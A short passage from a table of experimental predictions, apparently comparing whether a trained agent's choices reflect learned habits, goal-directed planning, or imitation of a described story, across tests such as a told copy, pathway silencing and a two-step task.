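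| A told copy takes the same tests | It may differ from the trained agent, because reading about a habit doesn't create one | It differs if training changed how the agent chooses | It behaves much like the trained model |
| Experimenters silence a pathway from cues to responses, if they can find one | Little purposeful behavior remains | Sensitivity returns if the agent also has goal-directed control | There is no habit pathway to find |
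| The two-step task, with an examination of the network's activity | Choices that look planned come from learned responses to the last trip | Some networks predict where each choice leads, and editing the prediction changes the choice | Choices follow whatever the story suggests, and change with its wording |
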